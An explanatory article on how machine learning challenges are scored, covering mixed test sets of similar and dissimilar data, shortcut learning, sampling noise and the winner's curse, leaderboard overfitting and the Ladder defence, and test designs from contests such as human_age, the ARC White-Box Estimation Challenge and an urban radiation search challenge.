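# Test sets that mix similar and dissimilar data to separate generalising entries from lucky ones

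## What a test set measures and how an entry can win without generalising

In a machine learning challenge, many teams work on the same prediction problem, such as finding a disease in a scan or judging from a photograph whether someone is old or young. An organiser ranks the teams by how well their solutions do on data with hidden answers. Companies and research groups run challenges to find good methods. The winner isn't always the method most likely to work in practice, although they usually assume it is. A method can come first by chance, or because it relies on a quirk of the contest's data that is missing everywhere else. One remedy is a mixed test set, which deliberately contains both data like the training data and data unlike it.

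### How a challenge works

The organiser starts with a collection of examples. Each has an input, such as a photograph, and a label, which is the right answer. Entrants receive some of the examples with their labels as training data and use them to build an entry, the model or method they submit for scoring. The organiser holds back the labels of the remaining examples, the test set, and compares each entry's predictions with those labels. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right.

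A challenge runs for weeks or months, and entrants want to know how they are doing during that time. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kaggle, a widely used contest platform, handles this. Kaggle divides the test set into a public and a private part and shuffles them together, so entrants have all the test inputs but shouldn't know which part each belongs to. Entrants submit predictions for every input. The server scores both parts but shows only the public score, in a running table called the leaderboard. When the contest closes, Kaggle releases the private scores, which decide the final ranking.

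Other organisers separate the two stages in time. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) recommends a development phase with repeated submissions and a public leaderboard, then a final phase in which each team submits once and is scored on a fresh test set. In some challenges, entrants submit code instead of predictions and never see the test inputs. The paper also insists that a challenge be a game of skill, not chance. Most countries require this by law, and a contest that fails the requirement could fall under gambling rules.

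### Similar and dissimilar data

Suppose the training examples come from a source D, and let L_D(f) be the error rate that an entry f would have over endlessly many examples from D. Nobody can measure L_D(f), so the organiser measures L_S(f), the error rate on a finite test set S, and hopes the two are close.

If S comes from the same source and the same process as the training data, it consists of similar data (technically, in-distribution data). Organisers usually get similar data by splitting one collection in two at random. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, explain that this works because every correlation in the training data recurs in the test data with the same characteristics. The test score is then a reasonable estimate of future performance as long as future data also come from D, although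 the correlations that recur include accidental ones.

Dissimilar data (out-of-distribution) are test examples from a source, condition or type absent from the training data. A domain is one such source or condition, for instance a single hospital. Data can differ from the training data in several ways, and the usual classification, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), starts from the joint probability of an input x and a label y, which factors in two ways:

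P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

- The inputs can change while the relation between input and label stays put. P(x) moves and P(y | x) does not. A textbook chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, has the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then meets cartoons. This is covariate shift.
- The labels can become more or less common. P(y) moves and P(x | y) does not. During an epidemic an infected person has the same symptoms as before, but there are more infected people. This is label shift.
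- The relation itself can change, so that the same input now has a different right answer. P(y | x) moves and P(x) does not. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right word depends on where the speaker lives. This is concept shift, or concept drift.

Covariate shift and label shift are easier to separate in theory than in data. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points out that the choice between them depends mostly on whether one assumes that the input causes the label or the label causes the input. The two are hard to separate because a change in how common a label is can also change the best prediction for a given input. Suppose 80% of infected people and 10% of healthy people have a fever. If one person in ten is infected, a feverish person has the disease with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If half the population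 is infected, that probability rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%.

Concept shift also limits what an organiser can reasonably test. If every cat were relabelled "dog" and the pictures stayed the same, no entry could detect the change. Dissimilar data can separate good entries from bad ones only if the rule the organiser wants entries to learn still holds for that data.

### Three sources of luck

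A generalising entry keeps its performance on new data, including the kinds of dissimilar data the organisers care about. A lucky entry ranks high but would not repeat its rank on suitable new data. An entry can be lucky in three ways.

The simplest way an entry can win without generalising is through sampling noise. A test set is a finite sample, so two equally good entries will get slightly different scores on it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) puts the 95% margin of error for a test set of 10,000 images at up to one percentage point either way. On the original test data for ImageNet, a standard image collection, the first and fourth models on the paper's list were only 0.4 points apart.

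Adaptive overfitting can occur when a team repeatedly alters its entry, checks the public score, and keeps the changes that raise it. After enough rounds, the entry may fit the public test examples better than it fits the source they came from. The private test set is meant to detect this. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores across 120 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the top submissions. The exceptions tended to have irregular splits or very small test sets. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

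The remaining source of luck is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same layout as the training pictures therefore can't show whether a network learned shape, location or pixel count.

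*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) has an even simpler example. The task is to recognise strings with a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and the training data are all binary strings of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that just lists those two strings agrees with every training example and can be shorter than the general rule. A learner that prefers the shortest rule that fits may therefore choose the list, and will then wrongly reject 000111.

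Real data have shortcuts of the same sort. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital a chest X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Careful organisers also create shortcuts by accident. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle competition on radio telescope data in which the organisers had inserted artificial "alien" signals using code with lower numerical precision than the real background. The difference shifted the averages very slightly, but enough to reveal the answers.

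### What a fresh sample can expose

Suppose the organiser now scores every entry again on a new test set S′, from a source D′. Recht and colleagues split the change in an entry's error rate into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The left bracket is the gap between the old test set and its source, which includes both the effect of adaptation and the old set's sampling noise. The middle bracket is the difference between the two sources, which is zero if S′ is similar data, because D′ then equals D. The right bracket is the new set's sampling noise. An entry that ranked high because of noise or adaptive overfitting will tend to drop on the new set, since neither carries over to examples that weren't used to choose the entry.

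An entry that relies on a shortcut can have a low error rate L_D on D, and testing it on fresh samples from D will not expose the shortcut, however many are drawn. The weakness appears only in the middle bracket, and only if the dissimilar data from D′ breaks the correlation that the shortcut depends on.

Similar data are hard to collect. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set from the same website, using images from a similar period and the original labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though the models' ranking barely changed. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to models having adapted to the original test set. A fresh sample collected years later is probably only nearly similar to the original data.

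### The human_age benchmark

One public challenge isolates the shortcut problem almost completely. In EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), entrants had to classify photographs of faces as old or young, and each photograph had the word "old" or "young" printed across it. In the 20,000 labelled training images, the word always matches the face. In the roughly 70,000 test images, which entrants received without labels, the four combinations of face and word appear in equal numbers, so the word matches half the time. The matching images are the similar data and the conflicting images are the dissimilar data. The score is accuracy over the whole test set, so the dissimilar share w, the weight of dissimilar data in the score, is one half.

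When the input is the whole photograph, the test changes the inputs by including images in which the word and the face conflict, but the face still determines the right answer. For an entry that uses only the word, the relation between input and label has changed, because the word "young" always appeared with a young face in training but does so only half the time in the test.

An entry that reads the faces perfectly and one that reads the words perfectly are both right on every training image and every matching test image. On the conflicting images, the face reader is always right and the word reader is always wrong, so they score 100% and 50% on the whole test set. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures this with the spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the correct label. The ratio is 1 in the human_age training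 data, 0.5 in the whole test set and 0 among the conflicting images. If an entry follows only the shortcut, its accuracy on any set of images equals that set's spurious ratio.

The training labels cannot show which of the two rules the organisers had in mind. Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) notes that with any complete correlation of this sort, some classifiers with zero error on the training data use the shortcut. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs and pushes the outputs to rely on different information. Someone then has to use extra data to pick the right output. EffiSciences let entrants use the leaderboard to do this, with several submissions to test different hypotheses. Feedback from the test set is normally a hazard, but here teams could use it to find out which rule was intended.

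An entry that classifies images perfectly by their words scores 50% over the whole set, the same as a coin toss, so total accuracy cannot distinguish it from an entry that has learned nothing. EffiSciences gave 64% as the DivDis baseline on human_age. An entry could reach 64% with 100% on the matching images and 28% on the conflicting ones, or with 64% on both. Scoring the matching and conflicting images separately distinguishes these cases.

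| Similar data | Dissimilar data | What the result suggests | Example on human_age |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The entry generalises, at least across the change tested | Reads the face |
| High | Low | The entry probably relies on a shortcut | Reads the word |
| Low | Low | The entry never learned the task, or only memorised its training examples | Guesses |
| Low | High | Unusual: chance, easier dissimilar data, or a rule that pays only there | Answers the opposite of the word |

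Most of the table follows the ordering of decision rules in Geirhos and colleagues. It starts with rules that fail even on the training data, followed by rules that fit the training data but fail on similar test data, then shortcuts, and finally the intended solution. The ordering does not include the case in the bottom row of the table.

The top row also needs to be read with caution, because the conflicting images break only the link between word and age. *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE*, a July 2026 Biometric Update report on software that estimates age from faces, describes how a model may mistake a six-year-old in lipstick for an adult. Changing the printed words would not affect an entry that judged age by makeup. If makeup tracked age in the photographs, that entry could score well on both halves of human_age without having learned to recognise age.

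### Why dissimilar data alone are not enough

Dropping the similar data from human_age and scoring entries only on the conflicting images would replace one shortcut with another. The word is always wrong in those images, so an entry that reads the word and answers the opposite would be right every time, and entrants with a leaderboard would soon discover this. In the even mixture, the word carries no information about the age of the face, so neither following the word nor reversing it beats guessing.

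A low score on dissimilar data can have two causes, and an organiser can tell them apart only by also scoring the entry on similar data. Suppose an entry gets 55% on scans from an unfamiliar hospital, where guessing would give 50%. If it gets 95% on scans from the hospitals it trained on, it learned something that doesn't hold at the new hospital, and a team might fix it by finding the shortcut it relies on. If it gets 55% on those scans too, it never learned to read scans at all.

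Even with both scores, the size of the drop needs careful interpretation. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world changes between training and test data, measures the drop as the difference between performance on similar and on dissimilar data, and calls how to measure it properly "a crucial but subtle question". *WILDS* had to choose the comparison case by case, because the preferred one was often impractical. The drop is unusually easy to interpret in human_age, because every test image is a face with a word on it and only the pairing of face and word differs. By contrast, scans from a new hospital may also be blurrier, or its patients harder to diagnose, in which case even an entry that uses no shortcut would lose accuracy there.

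## How often chance alone picks the winner

Sampling noise affects scores on both similar and dissimilar data. It matters more in a challenge than when evaluating a single model, because the organiser picks the entry with the highest score, and luck makes an entry more likely to be picked.

### The error in one score

Suppose an entry's true accuracy is p, meaning that it would get a share p of endlessly many examples right. On each test example it scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that result is p(1 − p). If the n examples are independent, the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy:

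SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points on 50 examples, 1.3 points on 1,000 and 0.4 points on 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

The n in the formula is the number of independent examples. The Kaggle contest mentioned earlier had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from seven people. Recordings from the same person resemble each other, so n is far smaller than 4,000.

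### The best of many equal entries

Now suppose m entries all have the same true accuracy p and make their mistakes independently. None of them deserves to win, but one of them will. If n is reasonably large, each score follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) around p with standard deviation SE, and the expected top score is

p + z_m × SE

Here z_m is the expected largest of m independent draws from the standard normal distribution. If Φ(z) is the chance that one draw falls below z, the chance that all m do is Φ(z)^m. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest draw, and averaging z over that density gives

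z_m = ∫ z · m · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(m−1) dz

where φ is the bell curve itself. The integral comes to 1.54 for 10 entries, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It never exceeds √(2 ln m), so it grows very slowly.

With 100 entries of true accuracy 0.80, the expected best score on 1,000 examples is 0.80 + 2.51 × 0.0126, or about 0.83. On 50 examples it is 0.80 + 2.51 × 0.0566, or about 0.94. These figures use a bell-curve approximation, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in their leaderboard paper *The Ladder*, call accurate when the test set is large and error rates aren't too close to zero. It is slightly off for 50 examples, where an exact calculation gives 0.93. The table shows expected top scores with this correction.

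| Entries, all with true accuracy 80% | 50 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.3% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 92.8% | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.8% | 84.0% | 81.3% |

In most contests, some entries really are better than others. Suppose one of 100 entries has a true accuracy of 82% and the rest have 80%. On a test set of 10,000 examples, the better entry almost always wins. On 1,000 examples, it wins only about one time in five, and chance picks the wrong winner the other four times. On 50 examples, it wins about one time in fifty, not much better than the one in a hundred it would get if the winner were drawn at random.

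Statisticians call the gap between a winner's score and its true performance the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem outside contests, when developers try many prompts or configurations of a language model on a set of benchmark examples and report the one that happened to score highest.

### Entries that make the same mistakes

Real entries don't make their mistakes independently. Teams use the same training data and often the same software, and they tend to fail on the same hard examples. Suppose the scores of any two entries would have correlation ρ if the organiser drew the test set again and again. The error in each score then has a shared part, with variance ρ × SE², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ) × SE². The shared part moves all the entries up or down together and can't change who wins. The expected best score is therefore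 only

p + z_m × SE × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the luckiest of 100 equal entries gains about 1.6 points on 1,000 examples instead of 3.2.

Blum and Hardt split the private test data from Photo Quality Prediction, a Kaggle contest with 200 teams, into random halves 20 times and rescored the top 50 submissions on each half. The scores varied noticeably between halves but were strongly correlated, with most of the 50 moving in the same direction in any one split. Blum and Hardt concluded that the best submissions used related classifiers that failed on roughly the same examples.

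Shared mistakes also make two entries easier to compare if the organiser compares them example by example. Suppose entry A scores 84% and entry B scores 82% on the same 1,000 examples. If the organiser treats the scores as independent measurements, the difference has a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000), or 1.7 points, so A's 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

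However, an example that both entries get right, or both get wrong, is no help in deciding which is better. Let b be the share of examples that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right. A's lead is b − c, and its variance is

(b + c − (b − c)²) / n

If A alone is right on 30 examples and B alone on 10, the lead is still 2 points, but the standard error falls to 0.63 points. A lead of more than three standard errors is strong evidence that A is better. If the two entries made mistakes independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 280 examples instead of 40, and pairing would not reduce the standard error.

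Even paired comparisons often fail to separate the leaders. Blum and Hardt used the photo contest's 8,400 private examples to compare the leader on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine submissions. After they corrected for making nine comparisons, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader.

### How feedback becomes a high score

So far the entrants have chosen their entries without seeing any test scores. On a public leaderboard they get a score after every submission, and they can use these scores to gain much more than they would from the luckiest of several blind entries. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that ignores the inputs. Suppose every label is 0 or 1 and the public test set has n examples.

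1. The entrant submits k lists of random guesses. Each list is right on about half of the public examples, with a standard error of 1/(2√n).
2. The entrant keeps the lists that scored better than one half, which is about half of them. Because of this selection, a surviving list is right on any given public example with probability of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n.
3. For each example, the entrant takes the answer that most of the surviving lists give, and submits the result. A majority of many slightly informed voters is right more often than any one of them, so the tiny advantages add up.

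The final entry's expected public accuracy exceeds one half by an amount roughly proportional to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 4,000 public labels. At that size, 1,000 random lists should produce a final entry that scores about 61% on the public labels, while the best single list would score only about 52.6%. The final entry still scores about 50% on the private examples, which is no better than guessing.

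Rounding the public scores does little to stop this attack, which works if the scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places at the time. The entrant also doesn't need to know which examples are public.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a rule for what the leaderboard shows. It keeps a record R, the lowest error rate so far. If a new entry's error rate on the public test set is below R by more than a fixed step η, the leaderboard shows that rate rounded to a multiple of η, and the rounded rate becomes the new R. Otherwise, it shows the old R.

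Under this rule, an entrant can't tell a random list that scores 50.6% from one that scores 49.4% unless one of them sets a record, so the entrant can no longer sort the lists in step 2. The record error rate lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by η only about 1/η times. This limits how much information the leaderboard releases about the hidden labels, however many entries arrive. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable η, the displayed record stays within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true error rate so far. An ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by an amount proportional to √(k/n). They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n), even if entrants fix all their entries in advance, because the best of many scores can still be partly luck.

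It's hard to choose η before a contest, so Blum and Hardt also propose a version that sets the step automatically. A new entry has to beat the record by one standard error of the paired difference, a lenient test that some lucky improvements will pass. But when Blum and Hardt changed their attack to target this version, the attack gained no more than the luckiest of k random lists would have. They also applied the rule to 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest, and only a few places in the top ten changed.

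The guarantee weakens if an entrant can open several accounts and run a separate ladder on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data the guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### How much entrants overfitted in practice

Blum and Hardt suggested that many contests might be safe without the Ladder. If entrants respond only when an entry clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Two studies from 2018 and 2019 did find less adaptive overfitting than people had feared.

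Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They gathered about 2,000 new images from the original source and ran 30 existing models on them. Every model lost accuracy, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. If years of competition had fitted the models to the old test set, the models with the best scores should have lost the most. They lost the least. The top model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, while widely used models at about 93% fell to about 85%. (Measured as a multiple of the original error rate, the better models did tend to lose more.)

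The ranking changed little, with no model moving more than four places. Some of those moves may be noise, because the top five models had been within 0.2 points of each other and a score on 2,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. Recht and colleagues attributed the general drop in scores to a small difference between the old and new images.

The Kaggle survey by Roelofs and colleagues avoided that complication, because most Kaggle contests divide their public and private examples at random. The 120 contests were all classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 used accuracy as the score, and the survey examined them in three steps:

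- It plotted public against private accuracy for every submission. Overfitting would show up as public scores that keep rising while private scores stall. In all but one contest the two rose together, and the organisers of the exception confirmed a problem with how they had split the data.
- It repeated the plots for the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. This is where the small gaps mentioned earlier appeared.
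- It calculated how often chance would produce each submission's gap if its mistakes fell at random between the public and private parts. Large gaps were more common than this predicted. They were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions.

The third result is consistent with mild adaptive overfitting. Correlated entries could also explain part of it, since the calculation assumes a separate random split for each submission. In very large test sets, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The five contests with clearly larger average gaps all had a faulty split or an effectively small test set. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as protection.

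An effect of less than one point can still decide a contest if the leaders are a few tenths of a point apart. The survey suggests that contest scores are roughly accurate, but it doesn't show that the right team usually wins. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because noise alone can reshuffle many teams with nearly equal scores.

### Leaderboards with several scores

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews several explanations for why reusing a test set does so little harm. One is that many contests have more than two classes, which makes attacks like Blum and Hardt's less effective. Another is that a model can't contain much information about the hidden labels if a short description of it is enough for an expert who knows the field but has seen nothing that leaked from the test set.

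*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites work from the same year in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test data, reached the top ranks of the ADMET leaderboards for predicting how the body handles drugs.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder's protection weakens when a leaderboard reports many criteria. Different users weight the criteria differently, so an entry can set a record under one weighting without being better under the others. Each record releases more information about the hidden labels. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the test set has to grow with √k.

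They tested this on four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their artificial entries sent each question at random to one of two language models, and they combined the promising entries by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt had done. They then counted false winners, meaning final entries that came first on the reused questions but not on held-back ones. On average, 95% of trials produced a false winner when the leaderboard showed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had dominated, compared with 49% when it showed only new records in the overall score.

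On one benchmark, requiring a margin of half a percentage point cut the false-winner rate from 93% to 67% with task scores and from 56% to 8% with overall records. These rates come from deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

The result suggests that, with a mixed test set, publishing one score for similar data and one for dissimilar data during a contest is probably fairly safe. Publishing a separate score for each of ten hospitals would be riskier.

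### The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge

Some organisers can make as much new test data as they like. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* introduced such a contest in 2026. Entrants receive a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) and must estimate its average output over random inputs. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. The organisers hope entrants will find programs that use the weights to get a better estimate with the same amount of computation. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, scores each entry by its squared error, reduced for entries that use less computation, and averages this over many networks.

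Each network counts as one test example. The organisers set the weights at random from a known distribution, so a new batch of networks comes from exactly the same distribution as the old one. Recht and colleagues could only approximate this match with photographs.

In the first phase, teams could submit up to 50 times a day. A participant's post, *A technique census of Phase 1*, mentions a write-up based on a scan of 1,405 graded submissions. If that many entries were equally good and independent, the best score would be more than three standard errors better than that entry's true performance. The leaderboard was also open to overfitting. marius_binner (2026), in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, asked about an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, a pattern very unlikely to occur by chance.

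The organisers replied that no leaderboard score would count towards the prizes. Each team could pick up to two first-phase submissions, and the organisers would run them on new networks generated from random seeds that neither phase had used. They would set the number of networks only after they knew which submissions were eligible, so that the test could reliably separate submissions with close scores. If scores are still too close to separate, AIcrowd's rules provide for generating more networks before any other tie-break.

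The paired standard error shows why it makes sense to choose the size late. If the difference between two entries varies from network to network with standard deviation s, and its average is Δ, the lead reaches two standard errors at about

n = (2s / Δ)²

networks. If s is ten times Δ, that means 400 networks, and a lead half as large would need 1,600. The organisers can't know s and Δ before they have seen the entries. There is a risk in adding networks until somebody is clearly ahead, however, because every extra look at the scores is another chance for noise to produce a clear lead. Organisers can avoid this by fixing the size after a trial run, or by demanding a larger lead each time they look.

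### What a fresh similar test set can rule out

Neither adaptive overfitting nor luck from the earlier round can raise a score on a fresh test set like this. In the example with 100 equal entries, the winner's expected score falls from 0.83 on the first 1,000 examples to 0.80 on a fresh set.

Choosing a winner from the fresh scores introduces some new luck. If an organiser rescored ten equal finalists on 1,000 new examples, the expected best score would be 0.82, which is above their true accuracy. A larger test set or fewer finalists would reduce this error. If two entries are equally good, chance decides between them however large the test set is.

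Testing on more networks of the same kind can't expose a shortcut or show how an entry would do on a different kind. The first-phase networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods were mostly variations on running the network and averaging. For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make other methods more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Even a noise-free first-phase ranking could therefore be wrong for the second phase. The Alignment Research Center ultimately wants methods for trained networks, but neither phase includes trained networks.

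## How mixed test sets are built

Splitting one collection at random produces only test data that is similar to the training data, so an organiser who wants to expose shortcuts has to plan the split. The organiser mainly has to decide which conditions to include in the training data and which to include only in the test.

### The nested design

In *How to Host a Data Competition*, Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for a contest among US government laboratories. The method starts from the region of interest, which is every combination of conditions in which the winning entry should work. Suppose the conditions are the speed of a vehicle carrying a radiation detector and the thickness of the shielding around a radioactive source. On a graph with one condition on each axis, the region is a square, with the easiest combination at the bottom left and the hardest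 at the top right.

- The private test set covers the whole square.
- The public test set covers less of it. The organisers leave out most or all of the hardest strip along the top and right edges, and they cut some gaps in the middle.
- The training data cover less still, with a wider strip missing and more gaps.

The outer strips test extrapolation, which is how well an entry handles conditions beyond the range of the training data. The gaps test interpolation, which is how well it handles conditions between those in the training data. An entry that does well on both sides of a gap but badly inside it has probably fitted details of the training examples.

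The private test set is mixed because it still includes the part of the square that the training data cover. The public test set is also mixed, and entrants can use their scores on it to adapt to some of the dissimilar data. They can't do this for the conditions that appear only in the private test set.

### The urban radiation search challenge

The contest ran from February to May 2018, and 16 teams made nearly 1,000 submissions. Oak Ridge National Laboratory simulated a radiation detector driving along city streets. For each simulated run, teams had to report whether there was a radioactive source on the street, which of six types it was, and when the detector passed it. The types included weapons-grade plutonium and a medical form of iodine. Buildings and pavements also give off radiation, which makes the sources harder to detect.

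The first version of the simulator covered only one stretch of one street. An entry could have done well by learning that street, but the organisers wanted methods that would work on any American city street. Oak Ridge therefore rebuilt the simulator to vary the surroundings. No split of the original runs would have solved the problem, because they all came from the same stretch of street.

Anderson-Cook and colleagues then generated a pool of runs ten times the size of the final datasets. They needed the surplus because every restriction on the training data and the public test set rules out some of the runs. They divided the conditions as follows:

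| Condition | Training data | Public test set | Private test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street layouts | Half | Three quarters | All |
| Source locations | Half | Three quarters | All |
| Speed, shielding and background radiation | Restricted range | Wider range | Full range |

The top two rows test interpolation, since the organisers considered the layouts about equally difficult. The bottom row tests extrapolation.

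If every layout occurs equally often with every location, these fractions multiply, so only a quarter of the private runs with a source (1/2 × 1/2) have both a layout and a location from the training data. In 5/16 of the runs, both occur in the public test set but at least one is missing from the training data. In the remaining 7/16, at least one occurs in neither the training data nor the public test set. About three quarters of these runs would be dissimilar data, even before counting higher speeds or heavier shielding.

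The organisers shuffled the public and private runs together so entrants couldn't easily tell which runs decided the final ranking. They also gave the six source types unequal numbers of runs, and varied the proportions between the two test sets, to stop entrants from exploiting the counts. When they repeated a scenario, they changed where the detector started and stopped, which made the repeats hard to recognise.

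After the contest, Anderson-Cook and colleagues modelled how each leading team's success depended on the conditions. The experts had expected sources to be harder to detect from a more distant traffic lane, but the lane rarely made a significant difference to detection. Higher speed did make sources harder to find, but it generally made runs without a source easier to classify, possibly because a short recording contains less background radiation to mistake for a source. An organiser who extends the test towards "harder" conditions may therefore make part of the task easier.

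A simulated region of interest can also be narrower than the real one. *Data for training and testing radiation detection algorithms in an urban environment* (Ghawaly, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020) describes the data for a public version of the contest in 2019. The data had eight street layouts, all assembled from the same seven city blocks and based on Knoxville, Tennessee, with no pedestrians or parked cars. An entry that handled an unfamiliar layout had probably not memorised the streets, but it might still have failed in another city, because the layout was largely a rearrangement of the same blocks.

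### Choosing examples of middling difficulty

Anderson-Cook and colleagues favour examples that a good entry will get right only some of the time, because examples that all entries get right or all get wrong don't help to rank the entries. They use success rates of 0.176 and 0.824 as reference points, which they take from the statistical theory of experiments.

The theory assumes that an entry's chance of success p depends on a single condition x through a logistic curve:

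p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t = a + bx

The organiser wants to estimate a and b as precisely as possible from a fixed number of examples. Suppose half of the examples are at some value t and the other half at −t. The usual measure of joint precision (the determinant of the information matrix) is greatest when t × p(1 − p) is greatest. Moving the two groups further apart increases t and helps to pin down the slope. But it also pushes the success rates towards 0 and 1, where p(1 − p) is small and the results carry little information. Setting the derivative to zero gives

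t(2p − 1) = 1

The solution is t ≈ 1.54, which puts half of the examples at a success rate of 0.824 and the other half at 0.176.

A real contest breaks most of these assumptions. There are many conditions and several questions, and each entry has its own curve. The organiser would also need to know the curve in advance to find the examples with those success rates. Anderson-Cook and colleagues therefore used the two numbers only as rough limits:

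1. They ran the best existing algorithm on the whole pool and modelled where it succeeded. This gave them a lower limit for the ability they expected from the leading entries.
2. They asked experts where an exceptional algorithm might still find a signal. This gave them an upper limit.
3. They gave more weight to conditions between very easy and nearly impossible, but kept some runs from the entire range.

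Examples near the middle of the curve are even more useful for ranking entries than for estimating the curve itself. Suppose two entries have logistic curves of the same shape, one is slightly better, and they make their mistakes independently. The number of examples needed to separate them is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is their approximate success rate. This number is smallest at a success rate of one half and about five times as large at 95%.

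When test cases are selected by difficulty, the score no longer estimates how often an entry would be right in ordinary use. Anderson-Cook and colleagues accepted this. They also didn't try to match the proportion of real streets that have no source, which they hoped was the overwhelming majority. Measuring difficulty with one existing algorithm may also put entries that resemble that algorithm at a disadvantage.

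### Telling entrants that the sets differ

Anderson-Cook and colleagues recommend telling entrants clearly that the training, public and private data differ. They argue that this is fairer and helps entrants set their expectations and choose suitable methods. It also reminds them to solve the general problem instead of tuning their entries to the data they have.

The argument seems right. An entrant who expects an ordinary random split has good reason to use every correlation in the training data, since all of them should recur in the test. Punishing that choice without warning would partly measure who guessed the organiser's intentions. But an organiser who describes exactly how the sets differ encourages entrants to build for that one difference, as happened with a dataset of questions about images discussed below.

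### Withholding a whole source or class

Few organisers can simulate their data. The simplest alternative is to keep every example from at least one source out of the training data. *Enginuity* (2026) describes a planned contest on reading engineering diagrams, with training data from the car industry. The hidden test set will add diagrams from private organisations in other industries, which may use different symbols and drawing styles.

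A withheld source tests an entry against everything that differs about that source at once. This is realistic, but a low score doesn't show which difference caused it. A single source may also be unrepresentative, which is why Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, criticise the common practice of withholding one domain at a time. They collected more than 230,000 photographs of 80 kinds of objects, animals and plants in shared contexts, such as on grass, around water or in dim light, so that they could withhold several contexts at once.

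In one experiment, networks were trained on six contexts and tested on four others. A network with ordinary training scored between 73% and 81%, depending on the context. Three methods each came first in at least one of the four test contexts. The two methods with the best averages, SWAD and EoA, both averaged about 79.5%, but SWAD led EoA by 1.1 points in one context and trailed it by 1.6 in another. If only one context had been withheld, the choice of context would have decided which of the two won.

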